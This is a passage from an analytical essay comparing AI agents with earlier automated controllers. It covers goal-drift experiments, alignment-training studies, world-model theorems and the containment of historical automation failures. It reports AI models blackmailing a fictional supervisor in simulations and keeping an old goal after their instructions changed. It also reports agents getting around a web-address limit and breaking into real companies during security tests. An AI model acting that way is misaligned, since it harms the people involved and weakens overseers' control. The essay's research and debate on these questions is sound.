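Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. When a model only had to estimate a block's height, it measured repeatedly because each measurement was noisy. When the estimate was the first step in building a tower, every model took significantly fewer measurements, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in a single toy environment in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024. The later agents that broke into real systems had the opposite fault, pursuing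 a request further than anyone wanted. A heating controller has neither fault, because its designer fixes how hard it works for each degree of error.

Other experiments test whether an agent keeps its goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway et al. (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated share portfolio and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News stories and e-mails from colleagues then nudged the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to change. The drift score ranged from 0, if the agent invested as it would have without the pressure, to 1, the maximum drift.

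With profit as the goal and a plain prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions as the goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Instructing the agent in the prompt to ignore everything else reduced drift considerably. In the hardest setting, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

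Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025 and found essentially no drift under the same kind of pressure. They then had these models take over from an older one, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted. Several continued the drift, although the correct goal was still in their instructions. Others recognised the goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

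Another of their experiments resembles changing a thermostat's set point. After an agent had pursued profits for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the goal in its standing instructions to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, though a version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting mostly switched. A thermostat's past heating doesn't affect its set point, but a language model receives its instructions and the record of its past actions in the same text, and training determines how much weight each gets.

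One result supports the comparison with controllers. *Drift No More?* (2025) finds that drift in long conversations settles at a steady level rather than growing without limit, and that reminding the model of its goal lowers that level. Similarly, a room heated under proportional control settles at a temperature below the set point, and a stronger response from the heater narrows the gap. If the finding also holds for agents with tools, an operator could reduce drift without knowing the cause.

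### When alignment training carries over

Developers try to give models goals and values that hold in untested situations. After Claude models blackmailed a fictional supervisor in simulations, Anthropic looked for training that would stop such behaviour in general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

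Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of examples brought it to about 1%.

A different set of conversations worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth of the text. In these, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, so the AI was not tempted to misbehave. Training on this advice also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit, whereas training on close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had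 the newer training.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They suggest that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One test supports this: Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

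Stories did not help on realistic tests in a similar experiment, described in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The experiment compared three versions of one model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another on as many about AIs choosing badly, and the third on neither. The first did best on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In more realistic tests with tools, the three were indistinguishable on average, and on one benchmark of conversations the version trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AIs.

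The two results don't contradict each other. Anthropic's documents described the character it wanted its own model to have, while OpenAI used another group's fictional scenarios and deliberately gave its models no safety training afterwards. Each company also tested only its own models. But a designer could not have predicted from the documents alone which ones would change a model's behaviour.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that identical training on good behaviour can give two models different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Inspecting only the later training would not reveal the difference. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company increasingly needs to study the inner workings of models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

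### The reply from older controllers

People who see AI as continuous with earlier controllers can point out that controllers were already learning in the 1960s. The third X-15, an American rocket plane, had an adaptive control system that adjusted the strength of its responses as air density changed. On 15 November 1967, the aircraft went into a spin at high altitude. After it recovered, the control system began to oscillate and failed to reduce its response as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. By then, Arthur Samuel's checkers program had also learned its own weights.

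Learning and its failures are not new, but these earlier machines learned how to reach a goal, not which goal to pursue. The X-15's system adjusted how strongly to respond, while its designers and pilot determined what it should hold. Samuel's program could not change its goal from winning to losing. In CoinRun, by contrast, the program ended up heading for a place its designers had never specified. A learned goal therefore differs in kind from a set point, although this difference separates some small game-playing programs from thermostats as much as it does language models.

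The second reply is that designers have always specified the wrong set points. Norbert Wiener knowingly minimised squared error although the gunners wanted hits, and the execution program in the 2010 flash crash followed trading volume although its owner wanted a good price. From the outside, a machine that was given the wrong goal looks much like one that learned it in training. The reply is strong on harm but weaker on prevention, because anyone who read the execution program's instructions could have seen that they left out price, whereas the CoinRun reward contained no mistake to find.

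Developers can also inspect and repeat a model's training, unlike an animal's upbringing. Arghal and colleagues partly recovered the agent's position and its goal from the activity inside GPT-OSS-20B. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training to correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults in tests that the agents had not trained against and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If correcting a trained model becomes this routine, it matters less that developers cannot adjust its goal directly, as they can a set point.

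However, good tests for these faults already existed, so somebody had found and described them beforehand. Inspection also has limits. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a person to read, so his team is working on ways to monitor the activity inside models directly.

The difference is clearest after a failure. Investigators traced Knight Capital's losses to one server running old code, a fault they could have shown to anyone who could read a program. Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible explanations for the blackmail, and had to train more models to find out which was probably right.

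## Whether world models and generality mark a difference in kind

Training gave the CoinRun program real skill as well as an unintended goal. Such skill depends partly on what a system can predict and how many situations it can handle, so world models and generality might also separate AI from earlier controllers. A world model is information inside a system from which one can predict the effects of its possible actions. But some cyberneticians held that every good controller has a model, in which case having one would not distinguish a language model from a steam-engine governor.

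### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that designers must make a model of the system they want to regulate, because any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as that system. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports more than 1,700 citations of the paper, but the writers who cite it disagree about whether it proves the claim in its title.

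Suppose a heater has settings of 0, 2 and 4 kW, the outdoor temperature is either 0°C or 10°C, and the room loses 0.2 kW for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors. Then 4 kW on the cold day and 2 kW on the mild day both give 20°C. A regulator that senses the outdoor temperature and picks the matching setting makes the room's temperature completely predictable. The theorem measures success only by predictability, so a regulator that kept the room at a steady 10°C would score just as well.

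When two actions lead to the same outcome, a regulator can choose between them at random without doing any worse. Conant and Ashby set aside regulators that do so as needlessly complex. The remaining regulators follow a rule with exactly one action for each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby count that rule as a model.

The rule can be almost trivial, though. If the weather never affects a cellar's temperature, the best rule is to leave the heater on one setting, and this "model" contains nothing about the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and prove a stronger theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth wrote that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He argued that the paper's claim is false if making a model means working out a system's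 variables and structure from information about them.

### Integral action as a model of a constant

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. According to Ruffini (2025) in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a given class of disturbances if it is to cancel them completely and keep working when the equipment differs slightly from the design.

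Integral action is the simplest case. A process that generates a constant only has to hold its value, and a running total of past error also holds its value while the error is zero. In the leaky room described earlier, the steady total of 4 kW represented a heat loss that the controller never measured.

If the outdoor temperature rises and falls over the day, the total always lags behind the change, and the room drifts a little above and below the set point. To cancel a smooth daily swing exactly, the controller needs an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period, and it uses the error to adjust the size and timing of the oscillation.

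These are models, but they contain very little information. A total of 4 kW could mean a room that loses 0.2 kW per degree when it is 20 degrees colder outside, or one that loses 0.4 kW per degree when it is 10 degrees colder. The total also doesn't indicate how much another kilowatt would warm the room. The controller copies how the disturbance behaves over time, but it has almost no information about what its own actions do, beyond the fact that heat raises the temperature.

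An on-off thermostat has no copy of a constant signal, so the room's temperature keeps cycling. Ruffini still considers it to contain a model, in a looser sense. By his definition, a regulator contains a model if knowing the regulator allows a shorter description of the world, and we can already infer from a thermostat's design that the heater warms the room.

The internal model principle also depends on strong assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that a common version assumes the controller stops reacting to the equipment once it is on target. A controller that has to keep correcting for random noise never does this. The paper also shows that one can describe the internal model as a set of beliefs, but only those of a reasoner that predicts the disturbance and never learns from what it observes.

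### Beliefs that an observer supplies

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) avoids such assumptions by changing what counts as having a model. Under its definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can attribute to it beliefs that change consistently as it acts and receives readings.

A thermostat passes this test, because an observer can treat the two states of its switch as beliefs about the room. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off, and the thermostat switches the heater off at 21°C and on at 19°C. At the start of each minute, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees if the heater is on and at 20 or 21 if it is off, so the observer can read each switch state as a belief that the temperature is one of those two values. If the heater is on and the next reading is 21, the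 switch moves to "off" and the attributed belief correctly becomes "20 or 21". If the next reading is 20 instead, a careful reasoner would know the exact temperature, but the attributed belief stays at "19 or 20". The theorem permits this because it allows a regulator to discard information.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute beliefs to any regulator that keeps its surroundings, or itself, within chosen limits, provided that nothing in the system happens at random and time moves in steps. The result even covers a doorstop, which has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, that the door is in one of the positions where it ought to be. The researchers call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue.

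The observer has to choose where the regulator ends, what its goal is and how it is pursuing that goal. Another observer could choose differently and attribute other beliefs to the regulator. In effect, the theorem gives mathematical form to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. It supports the continuum argument, but a definition that a doorstop satisfies can't help anyone judge how dangerous a machine is. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that a designer should always begin by building a model.

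### Does Watt's governor represent anything?

Philosophers have argued over Watt's governor in much the same terms. In a 1995 paper, Tim van Gelder imagined a computer that did the governor's job by measuring the engine's speed, comparing it with the set point, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve, passing symbols from one step to the next. Watt's governor has no such sequence, because the angle of its arms affects the engine's speed at the same time as the speed affects the angle. Van Gelder concluded that the angle doesn't represent the speed, and that a pair of linked equations describes the device better. He added that the angle matches the speed only when the engine runs steadily. Just after the load drops, the engine has sped up but the arms haven't yet swung out.

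William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve linkage uses it as a stand-in for a speed that couldn't move the valve directly. On this view, the mismatch after a sudden change is an error, like the lag of a car's speedometer needle during hard braking.

Bechtel has the better case, since the linkage does use the angle in place of the speed. But the angle reflects only the current speed. A planner needs to know things like how fast the engine would run with the valve half closed or with two looms disconnected, and nobody could work that out from the angle. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction between representing the present state of the world and predicting how actions would change it.

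### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Someone who asked a taxi driver for the best route between enough pairs of places could draw a street map from the answers, even if the driver had never seen a map. Richens and colleagues proved something similar about agents.

The environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. The agent always sees which state it is in. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for example a 0.7 chance that pressing a button opens a door.

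A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between such lists. A maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out ten repair steps or to find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the length of its longest list. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal of depth n or less.

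The theorem states that anyone who can see which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can estimate P with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| Goal depth n | P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | P = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 0.047 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.0047 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.0015 |

For a probability of 0.5, the error bound at depth 2 is 0.75, which is useless because no estimate can be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 101 the bound falls to 0.07. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent reveals an equally accurate model if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 1,001.

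For a rare event with a P of 0.001, however, the possible error is larger than P itself even at depth 1,001. An agent could therefore meet the standard without having learned that one of its actions causes a breakdown one time in a thousand.

The proof uses the agent's first move to measure the button's 0.7 probability of opening the door. An investigator gives the agent a goal with two options. The agent must first step left or right, then press the button 50 times, returning to it after each attempt. To succeed, the door must open at most k times if the agent stepped left, or more than k times if it stepped right. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its chance of success depends on choosing the likelier option at the start.

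With k at 34, the door has a 57% chance of opening more than 34 times in 50 attempts, so the agent should step right. With k at 35, the chance of more than 35 openings is only 45%, so it should step left. The switch at 35 out of 50 shows that P is about 0.7. An agent with a δ of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the wrong choice on either side would reduce the best chance of success by more than a tenth. Each attempt adds two items to the list, reaching the button to press it and getting the required result. The first step adds one more, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101.

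A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose an agent has to open a door on its next move by pressing one of two buttons. It makes the same choice whether the buttons work 60% and 50% of the time or 99% and 1% of the time, because it only has to press the better one. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover even rough limits on the probabilities from such an agent's choices. The agent can therefore be perfect at its task without a world model. A simple feedback controller, which responds to the present error and never has to plan a sequence of actions, is closer to this agent than to the maintenance robot.

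Unlike the beliefs in Virgo's theorem, the recovered probabilities don't depend on the observer's choice. An agent that succeeded with a door that opened 30% of the time would switch at about 15 out of 50, whatever anyone believed about it. The theorem that recovers these probabilities is therefore much better evidence than Virgo's for a boundary between simple controllers and general agents.

### What the theorem assumes

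The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, although nobody could build one for a world of any substantial size.

Real agents also fail completely at some goals, which breaks the condition that δ must hold for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested how much this matters by training agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

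*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two other assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it always sees the state it is in. An agent that flips a coin for its first step achieves at least half the best possible success on the two-option goals while revealing nothing, so the proof requires a δ below 0.5. Allowing random choice also loosens the guarantee, raising the largest possible error from 0.07 to 0.12 at depth 101 with P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1.

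The extension to agents with a limited view is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the button and press it often enough. Only the agent's first step requires any knowledge. The goals refer to what actually happens, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent sees, and that it might fail if the agent were penalized for being slow.

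He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. An investigator can offer the agent a choice between two lists, such as the door opening on the next press or staying shut for the next ten. This makes the theorem more relevant to real systems, which may handle simple choices well but not every complicated goal.

### A property that appears by degrees

This theorem does not refute Dennett's claim that there is no magic moment between a thermostat and a system that represents the world. Engineers can increase the depth and variety of an agent's goals one step at a time, and no single step gives it a world model. With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, for example, the bound first drops below 0.5 at depth 4 and keeps tightening as depth increases.

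But the two ends of the scale still differ in a testable way. An investigator can work out what each action does from the choices of an agent that handles deep goals, but not from those of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Whether to call this a difference in kind is partly a question of words, and a property that appears gradually can still matter a great deal.

World models predate modern AI, however. Since the 1970s, some oil refineries have used controllers that simulate the plant's response to several possible adjustments before making one. Deep Blue also searched ahead, using chess rules written in by its programmers. Both had world models in the sense used here, so having one doesn't by itself distinguish modern AI from earlier machines.

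Their models covered only a refinery and a chessboard. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers still use "world model" loosely, and suggests that "world" implies knowledge useful across many environments and tasks. Language models may acquire such knowledge because their training text describes a wide range of events, actions and consequences. The theorem doesn't prove that they have, since nobody has measured their failure rate over a suitable set of real-world goals. But a language model already handles many kinds of task, unlike the refinery controller, which has only one.

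Handling new goals also differs from handling a changed world. An agent in a factory may learn that a warning light and an overheating pump go together, which is enough for many goals while the factory stays as it is. If someone disconnects the light, the agent also needs to know that the pump's heat turns on the light and not the reverse. Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a model of what causes what. Their proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnosing a fault, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that also repairs the pump.

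### Routes that nobody listed

Generality matters for safety because a general planner can find ways to a goal that its designers never considered. A delivery robot that follows a painted line to a loading bay stops if someone locks a door along the line. A robot with a map of the building and the goal of reaching the bay may instead go through the fire exit and set off the alarm.

An inspector can check the first robot by walking along the line. To check the second, the inspector has to consider every route the map allows. With ten possible commands at each of six steps, there are a million sequences. Most achieve nothing, so a robot acting at random would rarely find one that works, but a planner with an accurate world model can. The Claude models that used shortened links to get around a limit on web addresses found such a sequence, whether or not they planned it in advance.

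Narrow machines can do enormous harm in ways their designers could have listed. MCAS, for example, had only one action. More general systems can also cause harm in ways that are hard to list in advance, which makes the usual remedy of blocking whatever caused the last accident less effective.

The same ability can make an agent safer. A robot that predicts that using the fire exit will set off the alarm can avoid the exit if its goal gives any weight to not disturbing people, whereas the line-following robot can't take the alarm into account. How a general planner uses its predictions therefore depends heavily on its goal.

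Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract an agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, which is one attraction of the method. But the method infers the world model from the agent's behaviour and goal, so an investigator has to know which goal the agent is pursuing. One can also work out how a good planner would act from a goal and a world model, or infer a goal, at least partly, from behaviour and a world model. An investigator who knows only the behaviour may be unable to determine either the goal or the world model. For example, the CoinRun program might have run past the coin because it was heading for the end of the level, or because it treated the end of the level as the place where the coin would be.

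The method would also require many questions. Even the small test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate, though many of them are zero. Richens and colleagues leave methods for larger environments to future work.

A planner is limited too, because it can't reliably achieve long sequences of goals in a world it can't learn to predict. Unlisted routes should therefore be most common where actions have regular effects and experiments are quick. Computer systems fit this description unusually well, since software mostly responds to the same command in the same way and an agent can try thousands of commands in an hour. That may be one reason the clearest cases of agents getting around restrictions come from computer networks, although developers also test their agents there more than anywhere else.

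## How well the failures were contained, and what that says about AI

Cutting the power to the trim motor stopped MCAS for as long as the power stayed off, but blocking one route may not stop an agent that can find another. Whether the record of earlier machines is reassuring therefore depends on how people contained the failures as well as how often they succeeded.

People often managed to stop a failure or to correct its cause, but not both.

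| Case | Time until it stopped | What stopped it | Harm | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | About 80 seconds to halt the spread; most of a day to restore power | Automatic disconnection at the French border | Over 50 million people without power | Excess voltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia |
| MCAS, 2018–19 | 135 days from the first crash to the US grounding | Regulators | 346 people killed in two crashes | Yes, before the grounding |
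| Air France 447, 2009 | Never; the aircraft crashed in under 4½ minutes | Nothing | 228 people killed | Other crews met the same fault and kept control |
| JetBlue 1230, 2025 | Seconds in flight; four weeks until the fleet-wide order | The autopilot, then Airbus and regulators | 22 minor injuries | Unclear, because the cause is disputed |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Under 5 minutes for futures; about 15 more for most shares | Probably an automatic pause, among other things | Nearly $1 trillion in value, temporarily | In another form, in 2015 |
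| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Staff | Over $460 million | No, but a smaller failure had come first |
| Crypto liquidations, 2025 | It ran its course | Buyers returned | Over $19 billion of positions closed | Exchanges still have no shared halt |
| Patriot clock, 1991 | 15 days from the first report to the repair | New software, a day too late | 28 soldiers killed, though an interceptor might have missed | Not publicly known |
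| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | 10 days from the first to the second | The US Air Force withdrew authority to fire | 3 aircrew killed | Similar errors in later tests |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Almost 5 minutes | An officer's ceasefire order | One jet lost | It repeated a weakness known since 2003 |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Over 4 years | Court cases | At least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts | No, but Michigan had made a similar mistake |
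| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | About 2 months from the first activity to the peak | Hugging Face detected it | Intrusions at two companies | OpenAI later disclosed six more reports |

The optimists are right that none of these failures kept spreading indefinitely, although three airline crews never regained control of their aircraft. People often corrected the cause only after a second failure, as with MCAS, or after ignoring a smaller one, as at Knight Capital. They could learn this way because the first failure left them able to respond. They would not have that chance with a machine whose first serious failure was irreversible.

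How long a failure lasted depended heavily on who had to act. Automatic devices took seconds, staff minutes, regulators weeks or months, and courts years. Knight lost over $10 million a minute on average. If the losses built up evenly, an automatic cut-off after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

### What did the containing

A narrow range of actions helped contain several of the failures. MCAS could only move the stabiliser, and Knight's router could only send orders, so people knew which machinery to disconnect even when they didn't know what had gone wrong. Robodebt's range was much wider, because its computer could raise a debt against anyone whose tax records disagreed with their reported income. A narrow range does more to limit the kinds of harm a machine can do than how severe the harm is, since MCAS's one badly designed action was enough to crash two airliners.

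The exchange's pause in 2010 overrode the trading programs from outside, so it stopped all their trades without anyone having to understand or repair a program. Spanish grid operators did not have time to connect the reactors available to them. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cut-out switch, but by then they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. On the crypto exchanges, nobody had the authority to pause the whole market.

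None of the earlier machines adapted to being stopped, which is easy to overlook because it was true in every case. MCAS started again five seconds after a pilot's correction, but it did not switch to another way of moving the stabiliser when a crew cut the power. People did adapt to safeguards in two of the cases. Chinese investors had reason to sell before a trading halt took effect, and Australian officials recalculated a woman's debt as zero to keep a judge from ruling on their method. Both cases suggest that a failure is much harder to contain when someone responds to the safeguard.

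When separate units fail one at a time, people have a chance to repair the others. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft did not affect the rest of the fleet, so regulators had time to act, though they used it badly. The Spanish power plants and the trading firms of 2010 were linked, because each withdrawal put pressure on the rest. Robodebt applied the same faulty rule to everyone at once.

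Finally, some investigators had the backing of authorities that could ground aircraft or fine companies. But the tribunal that rejected Robodebt's averaging hundreds of times could only decide individual cases, and the experts who investigated the Iberian blackout could only make recommendations. Authorities also don't always use the power they have. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after estimating that it might crash about 15 more times.

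The JetBlue upset came closest to having all five features, and it did little harm. The crypto cascade had few of them and continued until there were no positions left to close. Two cases can't prove that the features limited the harm, but they fit the idea that containment depends at least as much on a machine's surroundings as on its inner workings.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such features to carry over to AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that few real tasks require superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast part while people keep control of the whole system.

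They would rather borrow from older kinds of engineering than have a person approve every action, because that person tends to approve actions without checking them or to lose out to a competitor with a less safe system. A fail-safe puts a machine into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when a measurement crosses a threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, a machine gets only the access its task requires. They also recommend making actions reversible where possible, as exchanges did when they cancelled trades after the flash crash.

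Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to reward companies that keep their systems under control. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had the best safety record and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But they concede that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a product. The older cases differ in the same way. Investigators can usually connect a crash to an aircraft, but the harm from Robodebt was harder to trace because each recipient saw only one unexplained letter.

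Kapoor and Narayanan argue that organisations test machines on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The security tests of 2026 count against this argument, because they gave agents a route into real companies, and some developers found out only weeks or months later. Average scores can also hide occasional bad failures. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

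The essay excludes military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate, deeper analysis. That is a fair limit for an essay, but it leaves out cases in which armed forces let machines kill within seconds. Patriot was a missile system built for a narrow, fast task, and its crews still struggled to keep control of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor use history as evidence about which defences work, and do not claim that it supplies a base rate. They write that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, and a July 2024 essay that they list among their foundational work calls probabilities of AI existential risk too unreliable to inform policy.

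### The critics and the later statements

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues that control is useful for buying time while AI is close to human ability but would probably fail against much more capable systems. Similarly, a good password stops an ordinary thief but not a national intelligence service, which will find another way in. Spy agencies therefore also check whether their own staff are working for the enemy, and alignment is the equivalent of that check for AI.

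They also argue that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such figures mislead because most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Their reply is a good one about average use, but containment can depend on the least careful user, as in 2010, when one fund's crude sell program was enough to put a weak market under severe strain.

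The AI 2027 team's case against base rates relies on the example of the coronavirus. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated from the rising number of infections, with "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers were right. Their success shows the weakness of relying on a base rate when there is direct evidence of a process that could break the pattern. A single example can't show that base rates usually fail, though, and the team mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as an alarm that came to nothing.

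The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) raised a different objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepts that AI's economic effects have been gradual, but considers its risks abnormal because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not know about. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that governments should strengthen likely targets, such as hospitals, schools and power grids, before restricting what companies may release. They acknowledged that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They also acknowledged that the internet's early years were painful, with malware that spread by itself and 15-year-olds who could bring down major websites. People adapted, but only after billions of dollars in damage.

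The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) and the AI 2027 team jointly advise people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep current AI from controlling critical systems autonomously. All the signatories also accept that AI able to match top humans at virtually everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade.

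Narayanan and Kapoor have since made the condition on their view more explicit. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say they take that prospect seriously and are testing for it. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by AI agents, and the three plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control therefore applies to AI that is still limited by the world around it.

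### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Sociologists were arguing over records like this one long before language models. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, which he called interactive complexity, and events follow each other too quickly for anyone to intervene, which he called tight coupling. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

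The Iberian blackout fits this account closely, since relays meant to protect power plants spread the failure. So does the flash crash, in which trading firms' protective pauses removed the buyers. But Perrow's theory does not explain Robodebt, which was simple and slow. The MCAS crashes were closer to what he called component failure accidents, in which a part breaks and the consequences follow a path engineers could have anticipated. Perrow thought most accidents were of this more preventable kind.

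Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that did dangerous, tightly coupled work for years with few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backups and a willingness to let junior people stop an operation. On their reading, the Gettysburg's mistake happened because such conditions were missing. The cruiser had little time for joint training, for example. Perrow's followers could reply that a crew with several failing sources of information and seconds to decide will sometimes get it wrong, however well trained it is.

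The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found more support for Perrow. In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence, and he set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

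Both theories are hard to refute, because after an accident one side can say it was inevitable and the other that the organisation wasn't reliable enough. The Berkeley findings are the harder of the two to apply to AI agents. Carrier crews practise the same operations thousands of times with equipment they understand well, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months and can't fully explain how any of them works.

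### What a clean record can prove

Suppose N machines have run without causing a catastrophe, meaning here a failure that people never stop and that ruins a whole society. If each machine had the same independent chance p of causing one, the chance that none would is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p, which is about 3/N when N is large.

The bound depends on what counts as one machine. If each kind counts as one, N is six: governors and thermostats, grid controls, automatic flight control, trading programs, air-defence systems and automated benefit decisions. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3/6, or 50%, and the exact formula gives 39%. If each individual machine counts, the roughly 30,000 jets flown by the world's airlines alone give a bound of 3/30,000, or 0.01%. That is nearly 4,000 times lower than 39%, but the drop comes from changing the unit of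 counting, not from new evidence about AI.

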